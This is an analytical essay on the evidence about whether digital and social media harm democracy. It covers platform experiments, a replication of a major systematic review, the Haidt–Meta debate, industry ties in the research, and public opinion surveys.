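The review's reference list lacks two well-known causal studies that address its weakest points. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) studied the spread of mobile internet in many countries and found that it reduced confidence in government. The review's 24 causal studies provide little evidence of this kind on political trust. The loss was greater where the government censored the traditional press but not the internet, which suggests that people were learning things about their governments that the press had kept from them. The study therefore adds support to the claim that digital media lower trust, but it also gives reason to doubt that the loss is always harmful.

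Manacorda and Tesei (2020) found that mobile phones increased protest in Africa during economic downturns. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported finding no causal studies of participation in authoritarian regimes in Africa or the Middle East, so this study would have helped fill a gap they considered important. It covers mobile phones in general, not just internet access, which may be why the review's search missed it. Its result agrees with the Russian one and supports the review's conclusion that digital technology can mobilize people outside the established democracies.

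### Later experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 US election, academic researchers worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a series of large experiments. In one, they reduced the number of posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources and found little change in political attitudes. The team published this result in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* and later issued an Author Correction. In other experiments, the researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and again found little change.

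Another, much larger experiment in the series repeated the earlier test of leaving Facebook and added Instagram. Allcott and colleagues (2024) found that leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online, and had almost no effect on polarization. This supports the review's conclusion on participation but weakens its conclusion on polarization. The earlier test was one of the main causal studies behind that conclusion, and a larger team that included two of its four authors did not find the same effect in a different election.

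Recent experiments on X (formerly Twitter) suggest that what people see in their feeds matters more than whether they use a platform at all. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts with antidemocratic or hostile partisan content up or down in people's feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. This experiment is stronger evidence for a link between social media and affective polarization than most of the 24 studies offer, because it isolates the effect of a specific kind of post.

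Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm moved toward conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The experiment found no clear effect on affective polarization, so it does not support the review on that point. But it is a reason for caution about the 2020 experiments, which mostly took something away from people who had used the platforms for years, because turning off an algorithm may not reverse changes it has already made to people's views.

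## The replication and the public debate

In 2025 the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published work in the social sciences, released a replication of the review. Xia and colleagues, from Tongji University, Duke University and the University of Cambridge, repeated the original analysis and reached the same main results. They then screened 2,567 papers to extend the analysis to articles published up to 23 March 2024. Adding the 110 that met the original criteria did not change the overall findings.

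A systematic review involves thousands of small decisions about what to include and how to label it, and another team might have decided differently. The replication gives some assurance that the results do not come from a mistake by the original authors or from the date they stopped searching. The minor coding errors are not unusual. Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, rechecked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals and found coding errors in about a quarter of them, excluding trivial faults such as missing software packages.

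The 110 new articles make up only 18% of the combined 606, so adding them to the old ones could hardly overturn a clear majority, whatever their results. They have to be counted separately to show whether recent research agrees with older research.

A team that follows the same rules will collect the same kinds of studies, with the same faults. If people exaggerate when they answer questions about themselves, a hundred more surveys will contain the same exaggeration. The replication's cutoff date also fell about two months before Allcott and colleagues published their large experiment on leaving Facebook and Instagram, so the replication could not take account of their finding that leaving had almost no effect on polarization.

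### Haidt, Meta and The New Yorker

The preprint reached a large audience well before the paper appeared. On 11 April 2022 The Atlantic published *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid*, an essay by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. Haidt (2022) argued that trust between people, strong institutions and shared stories hold democracies together, and that social media had weakened all three. He traced the damage to changes that began in 2009, when Facebook introduced the "Like" button and Twitter the "Retweet" button. In his account, posts could then spread far beyond the writer's friends, and angry posts spread best. He argued that this gave a small number of aggressive users the power to attack anyone, and that more moderate people fell silent.

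Haidt cited the preprint as the most comprehensive review of the research and quoted its finding that most associations between digital media and trust appear detrimental. He also mentioned the benefits in less developed democracies. But he turned associations into causal claims about social media, writing that it "amplifies" polarization and "foments" populism. The review had covered digital media in general, including internet access and online newspapers. According to Haidt's CV, the essay had 4.7 million page views in 2022, more than any other in the magazine, so many more people probably read his summary than the review itself.

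The review cannot test his central claim that particular design changes made social media harmful. Testing it would require comparing platforms before and after the changes, or with and without the buttons. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues compared political outcomes and broad types of media.

Meta answered in the same month with *What the Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy and Daily Life*, by its head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury (2022). Raychoudhury pointed out that polarization had risen in some countries before Facebook existed and fallen in others while its use grew. In the United States, polarization had increased among the groups least likely to use the internet, and trust in government had been declining since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s. These are good reasons to doubt that social media are the main cause of either trend, but they do not rule out a smaller contribution.

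Raychoudhury also quoted Haidt's sentence about trust and replied that most credible studies do not show this, without mentioning the review Haidt had cited for it. He offered a different report as a better guide, from a German working group on digitization and democracy that had reached no clear consensus. Ralph Hertwig, a co-author of the review, belonged to that group. The review and the report need not conflict, because experts can disagree about what causes a link between digital media and lower trust even if most studies find one.

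On 28 July, in *Yes, Social Media Really Is Undermining Democracy*, Haidt objected to the evidence on national trends. The study behind it fitted one straight line to several decades of data for each country. If polarization fell for thirty years and then rose sharply after 2012, that line could still slope downward. Haidt asked Matthew Gentzkow, who co-wrote the study, to look for a bend in the early 2010s, and Gentzkow replied that there were too few data after 2010. The trends are therefore poor evidence against Haidt's argument and cannot support it either. Gentzkow also noted that Meta had failed to cite the 2020 experiment he had worked on with Allcott and colleagues, which found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization. His complaint was fair at the time, though the later, larger experiment did not find the same effect.

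Haidt conceded that researchers had not reached a consensus. He compared Meta's appeal to unsettled science with the one tobacco companies used to make. He also argued that platforms change too quickly for research to keep up, so researchers might not settle the question until the 2030s. He is right about the delay, since the newest articles in the review were already more than a year old when it appeared. However, as Haidt acknowledged, slow research leaves open whether social media do little harm or a lot.

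Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who interviewed Haidt and other researchers for The New Yorker, thought that social media might well harm democracy but found the research too contradictory for firm conclusions. The Columbia Journalism Review reported on his article in *Have the dangers of social media been overstated?* (2022). Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist he interviewed, had found that subscribers to the relevant channels account for almost all consumption of extremist content. This suggests that most of it reflects real demand rather than manipulation by the platform.

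### Why two collections of studies gave different impressions

Some of the disagreement concerned a public list of studies that Haidt keeps with Chris Bail, the sociologist who led one of the Twitter experiments among the review's 24 causal studies. The list, *Social Media and Political Dysfunction* (Haidt and Bail, 2021), sorts studies by whether they support or contradict the claim that social media cause a particular political harm. When CJR counted the entries in June 2022, 11 studies suggested that social media make people more polarized, while 14 suggested that they do not or were inconclusive. For echo chambers, the counts were 10 and 25. In the review, however, most of the associations with polarization are detrimental.

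The two collections differ in what they include.

| | Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues | Haidt and Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Media | internet access, online news, social media | social media with a feed of posts |
| Publication dates | 2001 to 2021 | 2014 onward |
| How studies got in | preregistered database search | studies under discussion, plus researchers' suggestions |
| Working papers | excluded, with rare exceptions | included if by established researchers |
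| Outcomes | benefits and harms | harms only |

Haidt and Bail were especially interested in experiments, which have produced more conflicting results on polarization than surveys have. Including working papers also adds some of the null results that journals are less likely to publish.

How reviewers classify a finding matters as much as which studies they select. Haidt and Bail list a survey by Barnidge (2017) as evidence of polarization. It found that American social media users notice more political disagreement than non-users. The review's scheme could count the same finding as beneficial contact with diverse views. Haidt and Bail also list Rathje and colleagues' (2021) study of 2.7 million posts, which found that users shared posts about political opponents about twice as often as posts about the writer's own side. That is good evidence about which posts spread, but it does not show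 that readers became more hostile.

CJR's count also combines contrary studies with inconclusive ones. If, for example, six of the 14 were inconclusive, the studies with a clear answer would favor a polarizing effect by 11 to 8. Haidt and Bail warn readers not to settle the question by adding up the studies, and the review's direction counting deserves similar caution. But the review's authors fixed their search plan in advance, so the totals depend less on which studies were famous. On the other hand, Haidt and Bail admit they began with a bias toward finding harm, which makes the number of contrary studies on their list more convincing.

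Lewis-Kraus's verdict therefore fits the evidence well on polarization and echo chambers but less well on participation, since most surveys and the best-known experiments indicate that digital media can mobilize people. Haidt and Bail acknowledge this evidence but leave it out of their list because the list is about harm.

### From "associations" to "causes"

The review is cautious about the full sample, describing associations that are "likely to be" beneficial or detrimental. The researchers' institutions were less consistent. In the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism*, Lewandowsky said that in mature democracies "social media use causes increased polarisation and decreased trust in institutions". The Max Planck Institute for Human Development released nearly the same text with a different quotation from him, that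 "the effects are complex". The Hertie School's *Are digital media bad for democracy?* answered the question in its title with "both".

The causal studies do not support the Bristol sentence as worded, because they contain little evidence on polarization in Europe or on trust in institutions in established democracies.

Both the Bristol and the Max Planck releases also describe falling trust in institutions as beneficial in emerging democracies. This view is defensible, but it conflicts with the review's main tally, which appears to count a loss of trust as detrimental everywhere. The releases do not mention that the overall result for trust depends partly on this classification.

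The replication brought a second round of publicity. The headline of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* continues "Digital media threatens democracy", while the Max Planck Society's *Digital media* phrased the same claim as a question. In the institute's text, Lorenz-Spreen said that the worrying trends continue. But more articles reporting the same link does not mean that polarization or distrust is getting worse, and most of the articles in the replication had already been counted in the original review.

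Oswald was more careful in the same release. She said that "correlative evidence" of negative influence was mounting and that researchers urgently needed to find out "What causes what?" Hertwig argued that the evidence was strong enough to justify developing strategies against the risks, which is a different claim from the one in the headline. His position is reasonable even if causation remains unsettled, because governments often act on risks before they have proof.

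### What experiments on individuals can miss

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and Lewandowsky later co-wrote *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2025), which discusses why the causal question is so hard to answer. The paper describes research on the causal effects of social media as "still inconclusive", which differs sharply from Lewandowsky's 2022 statement. It mainly argues against the belief that only randomized experiments can settle the question, and that experiments with small effects have therefore ruled out large ones.

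They use the Facebook voting experiment to illustrate the problem. The messages produced about 60,000 additional votes among the people who saw them, and another 280,000 among those people's friends. An analysis of direct effects alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

Contact between participants can also hide an effect within an experiment. If researchers show half of a group of friends fewer hostile posts, and that half then writes more politely to everyone, the other half will see a friendlier platform too. The difference between the halves will shrink, even though the change has helped both.

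Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point out that a short break from a platform may not undo the effects of years of use, just as longtime users of the language app Duolingo would not forget a language after a week without it. Short experiments may even suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a researcher who stopped measuring then might conclude that smoking is good for them.

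These are strong reasons not to treat a null result from a few weeks on Facebook as proof that social media have left society unchanged, but they are not evidence of harm. The paper argues that experiments probably underestimate effects, though it concedes that interactions between people can also dampen or reverse them. The same objections apply to experiments that found social media harmful, including some in the review. If critics could explain away every null result this way, the claim of harm would be untestable. The paper recommends experiments that treat whole communities or connected groups of friends, add new features to platforms instead of only removing old ones, and run for longer. It also recommends combining the results with observational data and simulations, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do.

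### Industry ties and access to data

Researchers who want to run such experiments usually need a platform's help, which gives companies influence over the field. In their 2026 study of 295 papers on social media in leading journals, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% had at least one author with recent ties to a technology company. Only 20% of the papers contained any information that could have let a reader identify a tie. The share rose to 66% when the team also counted ties among the papers' academic editors. They estimated that it would reach about 80% if anonymous peer reviewers had ties as often as named reviewers.

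Industry ties were concentrated among a few authors. Only 21% of the 1,210 had any, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of industry funding and collaboration. Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as independent ones, including in policy documents and the news.

These figures show how close the field is to the industry, but not that companies have changed its findings. The definition of a tie is broad enough that it is met if a single author wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee a few years earlier, on any subject. The study also has the same first author as the paper on the limits of experiments, so the two criticisms do not come from entirely separate groups. Still, the low rate of disclosure is a problem whether or not the ties led to bias, because readers cannot judge a conflict of interest they do not know about.

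Lorenz-Spreen and his colleagues had already asked for better access to platform data in their preprint. Hendrix reported that they considered this urgent because large platforms can change the behavior of huge numbers of people by altering their design. Facebook had voluntarily set up a partnership called Social Science One to share data with academics, but according to CJR it produced little that they could use. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor who had helped to found it, quit in frustration and came to support legislation.

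An article about the review in The Conversation (2022) described the European Union's Digital Services Act and the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, then a proposal in the United States, as steps in the right direction. The European law obliges the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to certain data. The European Commission had proposed it almost a year before the review's preprint appeared, so the review did not inspire it. A legal right to data would address a weakness that the review and the study of industry ties both exposed, because researchers would depend less on a company's goodwill to study its platform.

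### Public opinion

Researchers still disagree, but many members of the public have made up their minds. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, 64% of Americans said that social media are harming their democracy. *Americans Are Negative About Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (Fagan, 2026) also reports that opinion in many other countries has become significantly more negative. The report covers 37 countries, so it is good evidence of what people believe, though not that they are right. Users see insults and false stories in their own feeds, but they cannot observe what their country's politics would be like without social media. Their answers may also partly reflect years of headlines about the danger.
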